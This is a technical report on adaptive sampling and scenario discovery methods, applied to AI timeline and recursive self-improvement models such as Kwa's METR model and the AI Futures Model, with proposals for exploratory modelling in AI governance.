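Suppose a policy fails when one input is low and succeeds when it is high, with a single crossing in between. Ten evenly spaced runs cut the range into 11 intervals, so they locate the crossing to within 1/11 of the range. With bisection, the analyst runs the model at the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the crossing, and repeats. Ten runs then locate the crossing to within 1/1,024 of the range. An evenly spaced design would need 1,023 runs to match that.

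This comparison assumes that a run reveals only success or failure. If the output is a number, the analyst can also interpolate between runs. Suppose the output is x² and the threshold is 0.5, so the crossing is at x = 0.7071. Joining ten evenly spaced runs with straight lines puts the crossing at 0.7061, an error of 0.001. An adaptive search could start with runs at 0 and 1 and place each new run where the straight line crosses the threshold. It would try 0.5, 0.667, 0.7 and 0.706, and after six runs in total its error would be 0.0002 (own arithmetic). The adaptive search is still more accurate, but by much less than the comparison of 1/11 with 1/1,024 suggests.

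With d inputs, the typical gap between neighbouring runs in a fixed design of n runs shrinks only as n^(−1/d). Halving the gap takes four times as many runs with two inputs and 256 times as many with eight. Bisection alone does not solve this, because the boundary is now a surface. An analyst could trace it to within 1/32 of each input's range by bisecting along parallel lines through the cube, with five runs per line. This takes 32 lines and 160 runs with two inputs, compared with 1,024 runs for a full grid, but it takes 34 billion lines with eight inputs (own arithmetic). A feasible search has to assume that the boundary is fairly smooth, so that each run also provides information about nearby points, and a surrogate model makes that assumption explicit.

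### The sampling loop

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run a small space-filling design, such as ten runs per input.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted output and a standard deviation at every location.
3. Score thousands of candidate points by how close the prediction is to the threshold relative to its uncertainty.
4. Run the model at the candidate with the best score, add the result, and refit the surrogate.
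5. Repeat from step 3 until the surrogate is confident about which side of the threshold each candidate lies on, or the budget runs out.

Engineers who estimate the failure probabilities of structures often use the U score, which Echard, Gayton and Lemaire introduced in 2011:

U = |predicted mean − threshold| / standard deviation.

The next run goes where U is lowest. If the surrogate's errors follow a normal distribution, a point with U = 2 has a 2.3% chance of lying on the other side of the threshold from its prediction, and a point with U = 1 has a 15.9% chance.

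Suppose the threshold is 2. Point A has a predicted output of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so U is 0.1/0.05 = 2. Point B has a prediction of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so U is 0.6/0.6 = 1. The analyst runs B, although the prediction for A is closer to the threshold.

The score has a weakness, which a third point shows. Point C has a prediction of exactly 2 and a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its U is 0, so the analyst would run it first, but the result could hardly change the surrogate. Two other rules avoid this by rewarding uncertainty directly. Bryan and colleagues proposed the straddle rule in 2005, which picks the point with the highest value of

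1.96 × standard deviation − |predicted mean − threshold|.

In 2008 Ranjan, Bingham and Michailidis adapted expected improvement, a rule from optimization, to find contours, the lines or surfaces where an output equals a given value. A run's improvement is (1.96s)² − (y − T)² when y lies within 1.96s of T, and zero otherwise, where y is the unknown output, s is its standard deviation and T is the threshold. The analyst averages the improvement over the possible values of y and picks the point with the highest average. The table compares the rules, using values calculated for this report.

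| Point | Prediction | Standard deviation | U (lowest wins) | Straddle (highest wins) | Expected improvement (highest wins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 0.05 | 2 | −0.002 | 0.0025 |
| B | 1.4 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

All three rules score a candidate using only the prediction at that point. Stepwise uncertainty reduction, which Bect and colleagues applied to failure probabilities in 2012, also accounts for how much a run would reduce uncertainty at other locations. If p(x) is the probability that the output at x exceeds the threshold, the integral of p(1 − p) over the cube measures how much of the classification remains uncertain. For each candidate, the analyst calculates the expected value of this integral after a run there, then picks the candidate with the lowest expected value. Checking 1,000 candidates against 10,000 locations takes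 10 million calculations for every new run, so the method suits models that take minutes or hours per run.

A common rule with the U score is to stop sampling once every candidate has a U of at least 2. The rule relies on the surrogate's estimate of its errors, which is too low if the real output changes more abruptly than the surrogate assumes. A few new runs on both sides of the predicted boundary provide an independent check.

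Adaptive runs also distort simple counts. They gather around the boundary, so about half of them may be failures even if failures occupy only 2% of the input space. The density of a PRIM box is distorted in the same way. The analyst should therefore estimate these shares from the surrogate or the starting design, and record how each run was chosen.

### Yes-or-no outputs

Some models output only whether a run succeeded. The analyst can then fit a classifier, a statistical model that predicts the probability of success, and next run the model at inputs where that probability is close to 50%. Random forests, which REDS uses to label extra points for PRIM, and Gaussian process classifiers can both guide this choice.

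If the label comes from applying a threshold to a numerical output, it is better to model the output itself. In the lake problem, runs with pollution levels of 0.81 and 5 both fail a limit of 0.8, but only the first is evidence that the boundary is near.

When a model includes chance events, a classifier may predict a 50% probability of failure because the model really fails half the time at that point, or because the classifier has too little data. One way to tell is to fit 20 classifiers to random resamples of the runs. If all 20 predict about 50%, more runs there will only confirm that estimate. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, another run nearby is worthwhile.

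### Sampling the region itself

Other methods place runs inside the region of interest rather than at its edge. Van Droffelaar (2020), in *A dependent sampling approach to Scenario Discovery*, tested three Markov chain Monte Carlo methods. These propose each new point from the positions of earlier ones and accept it if it lies in the region or moves closer to it. The hardest test had 50 inputs and two separate regions, each defined by three inputs.

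With narrow input ranges, about 10% of Latin hypercube runs fell in one of the two regions. When the ranges were ten times wider, fewer than 1% did, regardless of the number of runs. Each region limits three inputs, so widening each range tenfold should cut the true share a thousandfold, to about 0.01%, or three runs in 30,000 (own arithmetic). PRIM can't find a rule from three runs. DREAM, the best adaptive method, generally placed about 90% of its runs inside the regions and found both in all 20 repetitions. For DREAM, 1,000 runs were too few to make out the regions, but 15,000 were enough.

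The simplest method, which moves by small random steps, often settled in one region and never reached the other. It also failed when the guiding score was almost flat far from the regions, because it then couldn't tell which way to move. Real models may have large flat areas like this, and they have complicated dynamics that the test shapes lacked. Van Droffelaar also warns that the runs suit only the outcome that guided the search. An analyst who later changes the definition of failure can reuse a Latin hypercube but has to repeat the adaptive search.

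### Searching for different kinds of behaviour

Boundary search requires a threshold, but an analyst may not yet know what behaviours a model can produce. The online guide *scenario discovery* contrasts sampling based only on inputs with adaptive sampling guided by outputs, for example by how rough the output curves are. Islam and Pruyt (2014), in *Adaptive sampling to explore the behavioral spectrum of system dynamics models*, applied an output-guided search to a model of mineral and metal scarcity that others had studied, and found behaviours that random sampling had missed. Pruyt and Islam (2015), in *On generating and exploring the behavior space of complex models*, developed the approach further.

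*From Modelling Uncertain Surprises to Simulating Black Swans* (Pruyt, 2015) explains that such searches become more necessary as models grow, because adding many plausible mechanisms and surprise events, such as a sudden epidemic or a burst of research money, creates more combinations than a fixed design can cover. In takeoff models, a diversity search might look for growth that accelerates and then stalls, or stalls and then restarts, patterns that a label such as "superintelligence by 2035" would not distinguish from steady growth.

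Such a search produces a catalogue of behaviours but does not measure how common they are. A behaviour that appears in 20 runs may occupy less of the input space than one that appears in two.

### Missed islands

A region of interest may consist of several separate parts. If the starting design misses one of them, a surrogate fitted to that design may predict with high confidence that the missed part is not of interest. The scoring rules then place every new run at the boundary already found.

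An island that fills 1% of the cube has a 61% chance of containing none of 50 independent random points. With eight inputs, such an island can still be wide, because a cube of that volume spans 56% of each input's range. Reserving some later runs for exploration reduces the risk of missing it. If the analyst makes 250 further runs and spreads a fifth of them over the whole cube, the chance of missing the island falls to 37%. Lowering it to 5% takes about 300 spread-out runs in total (own arithmetic). The right share therefore depends on the smallest island that would matter to the decision. One practical choice is to alternate between points chosen by the scoring rule and the next points of a scrambled Sobol sequence, which also provide an unbiased estimate of the region's size.

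### The acceleration boundary in Kwa's model

In Kwa's timeline model, with human labour L and compute C fixed, software efficiency S has the growth rate

g = S′/S = L^α · C^ζ · (1 − f)^(−α) · S^(−β).

When S rises by 1%, the last factor lowers g by about β%. Automation works in the opposite direction. Because the automated share of research tasks, f, follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of S, a 1% rise in S raises 1/(1 − f) by about vf%, where v is the speed of automation. That raises g by about αvf%. Growth therefore accelerates only if

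αvf > β (own derivation).

No design within Kwa's ranges can find the accelerating regime, however many runs it has or however well an algorithm chooses them. The largest possible α is 0.35, the largest v is 1/1.5, and f stays below 1, so the left side cannot exceed 0.233, while β is at least 0.3. Even with the other parameters at their most favourable values, reaching the regime would require β below 0.233, α above 0.45, or 1/v below 1.17. At the middle of the ranges, β is almost nine times as large as αv (own arithmetic).

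Kwa writes in a note for METR that the model cannot produce superexponential growth unless its inputs also grow superexponentially. This is true of lasting acceleration within his parameter ranges, but not of the equations in general. By my calculation, with β = 0.1 and the highest values of α and v, growth would start to accelerate once AI could do 43% of the tasks.

Labour and compute do grow in Kwa's simulations, which creates a second boundary. If g_L, g_C and g_S are the growth rates of labour, compute and software efficiency, then software growth speeds up whenever

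α·g_L + ζ·g_C + αvf·(g_S + g_C) > β·g_S.

With his growth rates for January 2026 and the other inputs at the middle of their ranges, this holds for β below about 0.54 (own derivation). That boundary lies inside his ranges, but the speed-up comes mainly from more people and chips, and it fades as software growth catches up with the growth of those inputs. An analyst who labels runs "accelerating" from the output curve alone would mix the two effects. Holding labour and compute fixed separates them.

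Moallemi and colleagues note that Kwakkel and Pruyt called in 2015 for more efficient ways to find the boundary of the uncertainty space. Here, we can use a condition derived from the equations to identify which range to question.

### The same condition in other models

The AI Futures Model has a similar boundary. Its developers define a "taste-only singularity", in which AI's improving research taste is enough to make progress faster and faster. If research taste doubles m times for every doubling of effective compute, then with compute fixed,

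S′ is proportional to S^(1−β+m),

and growth accelerates if m > β. Under Lifland's parameter choices for the original version of the model, 38% of simulations met this condition. A random sample therefore finds both regimes easily.

However, the regime did not determine the outcome, since many of the simulations that failed the condition still reached superintelligence quickly. The median simulation took five years to get there from the Automated Coder. The model also caps research taste, so acceleration cannot continue forever.

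Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a general form of these conditions. They draw a model as a network in which each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. With a single accumulating quantity A, such as algorithmic efficiency, adding the strengths of the loops gives the total elasticity of A′ with respect to A. If the total is below 1, growth slows as A rises. If it equals 1, growth is exponential. If it exceeds 1, growth accelerates without any increase in people or chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

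| Model | Effect of past progress | Loop through AI | Growth accelerates if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 1 − β | αvf | αvf > β |
| AI Futures, taste only | 1 − β | m | m > β |
| Cunningham and colleagues, baseline | Elasticity of A′ to A | Elasticity of capability to A × elasticity of A′ to capability | The two terms sum to more than 1 |

The shared form makes the models easier to compare. Kwa's loop is weak because it runs only through labour, whose exponent α is small. The AI Futures Model adds a loop through research taste. Running more samples of Kwa's model could not reveal the effect of this second loop, because the model leaves it out.

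When several quantities accumulate, as when revenue from better AI pays for more chips and data, the test uses a matrix of elasticities instead of a single sum. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1. These economic loops can sustain acceleration even when the research loop alone is too weak.

### Is the condition met today?

Cunningham and colleagues also make a rough calibration. They write the condition as a product of three terms, which must exceed 1:

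- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, so it equals 1.
- The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5, with capability measured by the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.
- The response of research effort to capability is unknown, so they solve for it. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each point on the index.

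Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Near the end of that period, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably too weak now but getting stronger.

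The conclusion depends heavily on the first term. Their survey of the evidence includes an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when all types of progress are counted, and a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The table shows the product of the three terms, which I calculated for four combinations, with research effort still tripling each year.

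| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Twofold productivity gain | Fourfold productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold a year | 0.59 | 1.18 |

One combination crosses the boundary, but its value is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate and think research effort now grows faster than they assumed. However, 9% is an average over the period, and the response to the latest models may be stronger. These data therefore don't show which side of the boundary the present position is on.

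A product above 1 may not stay there. Suppose training has two necessary processes with equal costs, and AI can improve only one of them. However efficient that process becomes, overall efficiency can at most double (own arithmetic). Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI could accelerate at narrow tasks, such as optimizing code, without accelerating at broader, economically useful ones.

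### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that a common equation, A′ = kA^r, hides this distinction, because any r above 1 produces both faster-than-exponential growth and a singularity, a date at which A becomes infinite. If A′ = A·log A, growth is still faster than exponential, but A stays finite at every date. For a general equation A′ = F(A) with F positive throughout, a singularity occurs only if the integral of 1/F(A) from the starting level to infinity is finite.

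Measuring the elasticity today can't settle whether a singularity lies ahead, because the integral covers all future levels of A, and faster growth at some levels can offset slower growth at others. Ord considers an elasticity above 1 to be limited evidence for an explosion.

He also points out that real improvement happens in steps, with AI systems helping to build a successor, which then helps build the next one. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. A singularity requires that the sum of all future generation times be finite and that capability grow without limit over the steps. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many steps fit before any date, so a singularity is impossible no matter how much each step achieves.

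For example, suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes 30% less time. Infinitely many generations would fit into 12/0.3 = 40 months. Now suppose no generation can take less than one month. The first seven take about 37 months, and every later one takes a month. If each generation multiplies capability by 1.5, growth settles at about 130-fold a year (own arithmetic), which is extremely fast but still exponential, with no singularity. Ord expects a similar sequence, with acceleration while generation times fall, then exponential growth at machine speed, then a plateau.

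Whether growth counts as "accelerating" also depends on the output's scale, because if A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. Taking the logarithm doesn't change whether a singularity occurs, but a singularity in one measure may mean little in another. For example, METR's time horizon became infinite in one version of the AI 2027 model, but Ord notes that this would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark.

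A speedup can also be dangerous without a change of regime. Ord gives the example of AI speeding up research tenfold without altering the shape of the growth curve, which would compress a decade of progress into a year. An analyst studying risk may therefore want to find the boundary beyond which research is ten times faster than today, as well as the boundary beyond which growth accelerates.

### When algebra beats sampling

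Algebra is better than sampling when the growth equation is short and the question is which regime it is in when outside inputs are fixed. The condition αvf > β applies to all input values, including those outside the chosen ranges. An ensemble over Kwa's ranges would find no self-sustaining acceleration in any run, whether that regime did not exist or lay just outside those ranges.

Even with wider ranges, the regime would be easy to miss. If the range for β started at 0.1 instead of 0.3, and the analyst sampled β, 1/v, the labour share and the total returns evenly, only about 0.8% of runs would meet the condition, even with automation nearly complete. A starting design of 50 random runs would miss the regime about two times in three (own arithmetic).

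Simulations can also be unreliable near a singularity. The equation A′ = A² with A = 1 at the start reaches infinity at time 1, but a program that adds 0.1 × A² at each time step of 0.1 gives A = 6.1 at time 1 (own arithmetic). Programs with better solvers may crash instead. Kwa cut off his trajectories at 99.9999% automation to keep the calculation stable. Calculating the label from the condition avoids both the false finite value and the crash.

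Sampling is necessary when the outcome depends on the whole path. No short formula gives the date of 99% automation in Kwa's model, because it depends on the starting share of automation and the future growth of labour and compute, as well as on α, v and β. In the AI Futures Model, the condition m > β determines whether taste alone can accelerate progress, but not when the caps on taste will stop that acceleration.

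The two approaches also work well together. If the analyst adds αvf/β to the data as a column, PRIM can describe the boundary exactly with a single limit at 1. A known boundary is a good test for an adaptive sampler. If the sampler cannot find αvf = β on suitably widened ranges, the analyst has little reason to trust it to find a boundary that has no formula, such as 99% automation by 2035.

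## Exploring an eight-parameter AI timeline model

Kwa's model is small enough to explore in part with a pocket calculator. The study below uses the equations and ranges he published with METR in February 2026, but treats the ranges as limits to explore rather than as probability distributions. All model results in this section are this report's own calculations.

### A formula for long-run growth

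The derivation starts from the growth rate of software efficiency S, given earlier for labour L, compute C and automated share f:

g_S = L^α · C^ζ · (1 − f)^(−α) · S^(−β).

When f is close to 1, the share left to people, 1 − f, shrinks in proportion to (CS)^(−v). Substituting this gives

g_S ∝ L^α · C^(ζ + αv) · S^(αv − β).

Suppose labour and compute grow at constant rates g_L and g_C. Software growth is then steady only if the effects of all three on g_S cancel out:

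α·g_L + (ζ + αv)·g_C − (β − αv)·g_S = 0.

Solving for g_S gives the long-run growth rate:

g_S = [α·g_L + (ζ + αv)·g_C] / (β − αv).

These are continuous rates, so a quantity with growth rate g is multiplied by e^g each year. Until 2029, Kwa has labour doubling and compute growing 2.6-fold every year, so g_L = ln 2 = 0.693 and g_C = ln 2.6 = 0.956. At the midpoints of his ranges, labour's share of the returns is 0.235, total returns are 0.9, β is 0.65 and 1/v is 2.85. This makes α = 0.2115, ζ = 0.6885 and αv = 0.0742. The formula gives

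g_S = (0.147 + 0.729) / 0.576 = 1.52,

or 4.6-fold growth a year, slightly below the 5-fold rate that Kwa assumes for January 2026.

The growth rates of labour and compute matter as much as the parameters. By 2058, Kwa has labour growing by 10% a year and compute by 25%. At those rates, software grows only 1.4-fold a year with the same midpoint parameters.

### Eight runs

An eight-run Latin hypercube, with each run in the middle of its slices, can cover the four parameters in the formula. The slices are paired so that the correlation between any two inputs is exactly zero.

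| Run | Labour share | Total returns | β | 1/v | αv | g_S | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.249 | 0.938 | 0.869 | 4.03 | 0.058 | 1.10 | 3.0-fold |
| 2 | 0.192 | 0.913 | 0.344 | 3.69 | 0.047 | 2.94 | 19-fold |
| 3 | 0.163 | 0.988 | 0.694 | 2.34 | 0.069 | 1.55 | 4.7-fold |
| 4 | 0.134 | 0.838 | 0.781 | 3.02 | 0.037 | 1.08 | 3.0-fold |
| 5 | 0.221 | 0.863 | 0.431 | 1.67 | 0.114 | 2.78 | 16-fold |
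| 6 | 0.278 | 0.888 | 0.956 | 2.01 | 0.123 | 1.08 | 2.9-fold |
| 7 | 0.307 | 0.813 | 0.606 | 3.36 | 0.074 | 1.47 | 4.3-fold |
| 8 | 0.336 | 0.963 | 0.519 | 2.68 | 0.120 | 2.39 | 11-fold |

A run can be called "fast" if its long-run growth is above the January 2026 rate of 5-fold a year. Runs 2, 5 and 8 are fast, and they have the three lowest values of β. The highest β among the fast runs is 0.519 and the lowest among the others is 0.606, so a candidate rule is that growth is fast when β is below about 0.56. In these eight runs, the rule has 100% coverage and 100% density.

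Eight runs are too few to establish such a rule. If three "fast" labels were assigned at random, they would have a one in seven chance of falling on the three lowest or three highest values of some input. The limit could also lie anywhere between 0.519 and 0.606, and the runs can't show whether one limit on β is enough. Run 7 has a lower β than run 3 but grows more slowly, mainly because its total returns are lower.

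The rule can be checked against the formula. Setting g_S to ln 5 and solving for β shows that the true limit on β varies from 0.50 to 0.91, depending on the other three inputs. If all four inputs are sampled evenly, 47% of runs are fast. Of the runs that meet the rule, 99% are fast (its density), so the rule is a good warning sign of fast growth. However, it captures only 79% of the fast runs.

### Two runs below the published range

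Kwa's range for β stops at 0.3. Repeating runs 2 and 5 with β = 0.1 and everything else unchanged gives very different results.

In run 2, β is still larger than αv, so growth settles at a steady rate of about 16 million-fold a year. Growth that fast is a reason to doubt that the equations still describe anything real.

In run 5, αv is 0.114, which exceeds β and makes the formula's denominator negative. Growth then keeps accelerating and no steady rate exists, so the formula's result of −63 does not mean that software efficiency shrinks. If AI could already do nearly all research tasks and software were growing 5-fold a year, S would become infinite in about four years. A program that didn't check the denominator would record this run as the slowest in the study, although it is the fastest.

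Both runs are "fast" under the original rule, so that label doesn't distinguish them. The analyst needs a second label, based on the acceleration condition derived earlier (αvf > β), to separate the two regimes.

### Growth rates and arrival dates

The formula gives a long-run growth rate but doesn't directly give the date when AI will automate 99% of research. β has more effect than 1/v on long-run growth, while 1/v matters more for the arrival date. With the other inputs at their midpoints, moving β across its range changes long-run growth from 48-fold to 2.6-fold a year, whereas moving 1/v across its range changes it only from 6.3-fold to 4.1-fold.

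Finding the date requires numerical integration, which means stepping the equations forward in time. The table shows approximate dates for four runs, calculated with steps of a year or less. The initial automated share is 37.5%, the returns are at their midpoints, and labour and compute keep their faster growth through the end of 2029.

| | β = 0.65 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/v = 2.85 | Mid-2032 | End of 2034 |
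| 1/v = 4.2 | Mid-2037 | Late 2041 |

The first date agrees with Kwa's median, a useful check on the calculation. The two inputs also interact, since raising β delays 99% automation by a little over two years when 1/v is 2.85 but by about four years when 1/v is 4.2.

The run with 1/v = 4.2 and β = 0.65 is a counterexample to Kwa's remark that dates after 2036 need both slow automation and a high β, since 0.65 is only the middle of the range for β. Its date would be even later if the growth of labour and compute slowed at the start of 2029 instead of the end. A high β alone did not produce a date after 2036 in this table. Four runs cannot show how often slow automation alone is enough, or what happens when the returns or the starting share of automation change.

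### A design for the full study

A full study would vary everything that Kwa sampled, and also the quantities he fixed. The wider ranges below are illustrative.

| Input | Kwa's value or range | Wider range |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of the returns | 0.12 to 0.35 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Total returns | 0.8 to 1 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 | 0.1 to 1.2 |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 | 1 to 6 |
| Share automated in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
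| Software growth in January 2026 | 5-fold a year | 3- to 10-fold, on a logarithmic scale |
| Labour growth before the slowdown | 2-fold a year | 1.2- to 3-fold |
| Labour growth after it | 10% a year | 0 to 50% |
| Compute growth before the slowdown | 2.6-fold a year | 1.5- to 4-fold |
| Final compute growth | 1.25-fold a year | 1- to 2-fold |
| Year of the slowdown | 2029 | 2027 to 2035 |

Five switches would cover disputed parts of the model's structure. Kwa's note lists most of these as differences between his model and the AI Futures Model.

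- **Substitution between tasks.** Kwa assumes that more work on one research task cannot make up for too little on another. The AI Futures Model allows weak substitution.
- **Labour and compute.** In Kwa's model, enough compute can make up for any shortage of labour. In the AI Futures Model, a shortage of either limits progress more strongly.
- **Full automation.** Kwa's automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it. The default curve for coding in the AI Futures Model levels off at 105%, so AI eventually does all of it.
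- **Research taste.** Kwa leaves out this feedback loop. Including it adds a twelfth continuous input, the strength of the loop.
- **The automation curve.** Kwa uses an S-shaped curve on which, once AI does most of the work, each further gain in capability automates a constant fraction of what remains. An alternative could make the last few tasks much harder.

The switches have 32 combinations. Running the same 2,048 scrambled Sobol points through each one takes 65,536 runs and produces matched sets that isolate the effect of the model's structure. At a hundredth of a second per run, the whole ensemble takes about 11 minutes on one processor.

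For each run, the program should record the dates of 50% and 99% automation, the highest software growth rate, whether the acceleration condition ever held, and whether the solver failed. Some runs will not reach 99% before the simulation ends, and the analyst should label these as late rather than delete them.

The first rule search should use Kwa's published ranges, because his remark is about those. The analyst labels runs that reach 99% after 2036 and tests the box "1/v above 3.6 and β above 0.9". If late dates need both conditions, nearly every late run lies inside the box, so its coverage is close to 100%, though its density could still be low. PRIM favours density, so it could choose a dense box that misses many late runs. Comparing the two-condition box with one that limits only 1/v would show whether β belongs in the rule.

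The second search should use the wider ranges, first within each structure and then across all of them. A condition that appears under most structures is more likely to hold generally.

### Whether plain Monte Carlo is enough

Kwa's model runs so quickly that there is little need to choose a space-filling sampler over independent random sampling. With 10,000 runs, random points would leave no important gap in any single input, and plenty of runs would satisfy most rules with two or three conditions.

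The distribution from which the analyst draws those points matters more. Under a symmetric triangular distribution, 12.5% of values fall in the top quarter of the range. About 1.6% of runs then combine a high β with a high 1/v, compared with 6.3% in a uniform ensemble. On average, fewer than one of the 40 trajectories in Kwa's graphs would fall in that corner. A sample of 10,000 from his distributions would contain about 156 such runs, enough to test his remark. Monte Carlo is therefore useful for exploration if the analyst makes enough runs, keeps the inputs with the outputs, and searches them for rules.

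### Structure and shared assumptions

A more serious objection is that the equations matter more than the parameters. For example, if the long-run formula includes research taste that grows as the m-th power of effective compute, m is added to αv in both the numerator and the denominator. With m = 0.3 and the other inputs at their midpoints, this raises long-run growth from 4.6-fold to 68-fold a year, a larger increase than lowering β from its midpoint to 0.3 produces.

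Structural switches can cover only the alternatives that somebody has proposed. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, therefore recommend that funders support competing models with different structural assumptions. Otherwise, apparent agreement among models may come from shared blind spots. They disclose that language models drafted most of the RAND report's text under the direction of human researchers, who checked and revised it.

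The same concern applies to the parameter ranges. Kwa took his from other timeline models and from asking around, so an ensemble over them explores the opinions of a small group. Sarma and colleagues describe a field with few independent modellers, in which outsiders have not systematically reproduced influential models or tested their sensitivity. Titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model is a partial exception. Kwa's own model is a weaker exception, because he built it by simplifying an existing one. He found the original model's conclusions fairly robust to simplification, but the two models share much of their basic structure.

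Wider ranges reduce the dependence on those opinions, but they also include combinations that nobody finds believable. Run 2 with β = 0.1 is probably one of them. The analyst can still learn which limits, such as the lower limit of β, affect the conclusions, and outside reviewers should examine those limits first.

### How far data could narrow the ranges

Much of the input space may conflict with progress already observed. Before automation mattered, the long-run formula reduces to

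g_S = (α·g_L + ζ·g_C) / β.

If software efficiency was growing steadily during that period, an analyst can solve this for β. If labour and compute grow as in Kwa's model and the returns are at their midpoints, 5-fold annual growth implies a β of 0.50. Varying the returns across their ranges moves β only between 0.43 and 0.57, so this constraint would rule out about four fifths of the range for β. It would also make every remaining run fast, because automation can only add to the 5-fold rate.

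But this calibration depends on how fast software efficiency was growing, which is poorly measured. β would be 0.73 if efficiency was growing 3-fold a year and 0.35 if it was growing 10-fold. Kwa names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two key uncertainties behind timelines. The steady-growth assumption is also doubtful, since investment in AI has changed quickly.

The other key uncertainty is how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks automated. Two measurements of that share would give an estimate of 1/v:

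1/v = (change in ln CS) / (change in ln(f/(1 − f))).

Suppose AI could do 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, while effective compute grew 13-fold. Then 1/v is 2.9, and the slower half of Kwa's range looks less plausible. If the first share was 30%, 1/v is 7.6, far outside his range. In his model, AI makes researchers 1.25 times as productive when it can do 20% of tasks and 1.43 times as productive when it can do 30%, a difference that surveys could easily miss. To measure automation better, Kwa suggests controlled trials, transcripts of real work with coding agents, and comparisons of older and newer AI models.

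Calibration and exploration are therefore compatible. The analyst can reweight the full ensemble to fit a new measurement, check whether the rule changes, and remove the weights if the measurement later proves wrong.

### Finding a decision to test

Robust decision making starts from strategies, and Kwa's model has none. An ensemble of its runs can therefore show what early or late dates depend on, but not which policy performs well.

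Sarma and colleagues make a similar criticism of forecasts in general. An official who is told that an event has a 20% chance does not learn whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic choices.

*GATE* (2025) describes an interactive version of Epoch AI's GATE model that lets users combine different parameters with policy interventions. In Kwa's model, compute growth (g_C) could serve as a policy lever. Halving g_C at the midpoints reduces long-run software growth from 4.6-fold to 2.4-fold a year. Whether that is desirable depends on outcomes the model does not include, such as accidents, economic benefits and the response of other countries.

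A decision about timing needs fewer additions. Suppose a government wants to complete a four-year safety programme before AI can do 99% of AI research. It can start immediately or wait for a warning sign. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revisit their long-timeline assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, but caution against automatic trip wires.

In Kwa's model, the time from 50% to 99% automation is

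(1/v) · ln 99 / (g_C + g_S).

If effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, as it did in January 2026 on Kwa's assumptions, this takes between 2.7 and 7.5 years, depending on 1/v. A programme that starts at the 50% mark therefore finishes too late if 1/v is below 2.2. If the share was 25% in January 2026, a programme that started then would finish too late only if 1/v was below 1.8. Starting then instead of waiting for the 50% mark changes whether the programme finishes in time only when 1/v is between 1.8 and 2.2.

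The government can then compare the cost of starting early with the harm of finishing late, and judge whether 1/v is likely to lie in that narrow interval. A two-year programme could start at the 50% mark and still finish in time throughout Kwa's range. Slower compute growth would lengthen the warning time and self-reinforcing acceleration would shorten it, so the full ensemble should test both.

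### Proposals for AI governance

Several writers have proposed exploratory modeling for AI policy more broadly. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance. It recommends simulating how people and institutions interact to test regulations before governments adopt them. Such models are valuable because they reveal unintended consequences and adaptive responses. Regulators then treat a policy as a hypothesis to test and revise.

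In *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, Drescher (2026) proposes more concretely that a developer build an open-source model with a framework such as the EMA Workbench and use it to generate tens of thousands of scenarios. Think tanks would adapt the model, test their strategies, and use PRIM to find the conditions under which they fail. They would then choose signposts, which are observable events that trigger a prepared change of plan. A more expensive version would add a consultancy that builds a model for each client.

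As of June 2026, Drescher knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. Her examples are mostly political events. China might move against Taiwan by blockading chip exports, blockading supplies or invading. Taiwan's chip factories might be destroyed, defended, captured intact or left idle. The United States might have taken any, all or none of three steps, which are building domestic factories, stockpiling chips and offering residence to Taiwanese engineers. These possibilities make 96 combinations before any continuous input varies.

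Kwa's model could estimate how part of such a scenario would affect AI progress. If a blockade stopped compute growth but research staff kept doubling every year, the midpoint formula would give long-run software growth of 1.3-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold. But the equations cannot predict whether a blockade would happen, how long it would last, or how governments would respond. A governance model would need rules for that behaviour, and analysts have even less data to test those rules than to test β or v.

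Drescher also warns that think tanks may lack the time to use the software, and that signposts may appear too late when governments and companies keep their plans secret. If many organisations adapt the same base model, their strategies may fail together in situations that the model leaves out. She considers that risk smaller than the benefits and suggests that think tanks coordinate to limit it. Using several base models built by separate teams would address the risk more directly and provide the competing structures that Sarma and colleagues want for AI forecasts.

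A sensible first project would model only the timing decision above, a much smaller task than modelling AI governance in general. It needs one published timeline model, two strategies, a few programme lengths and a measure of success. An analyst could build it in the EMA Workbench, publish every run, and invite other forecasters to substitute their own equations. If the same conditions separate success from failure in several independently built models, analysts would have a tested component for a larger governance model.
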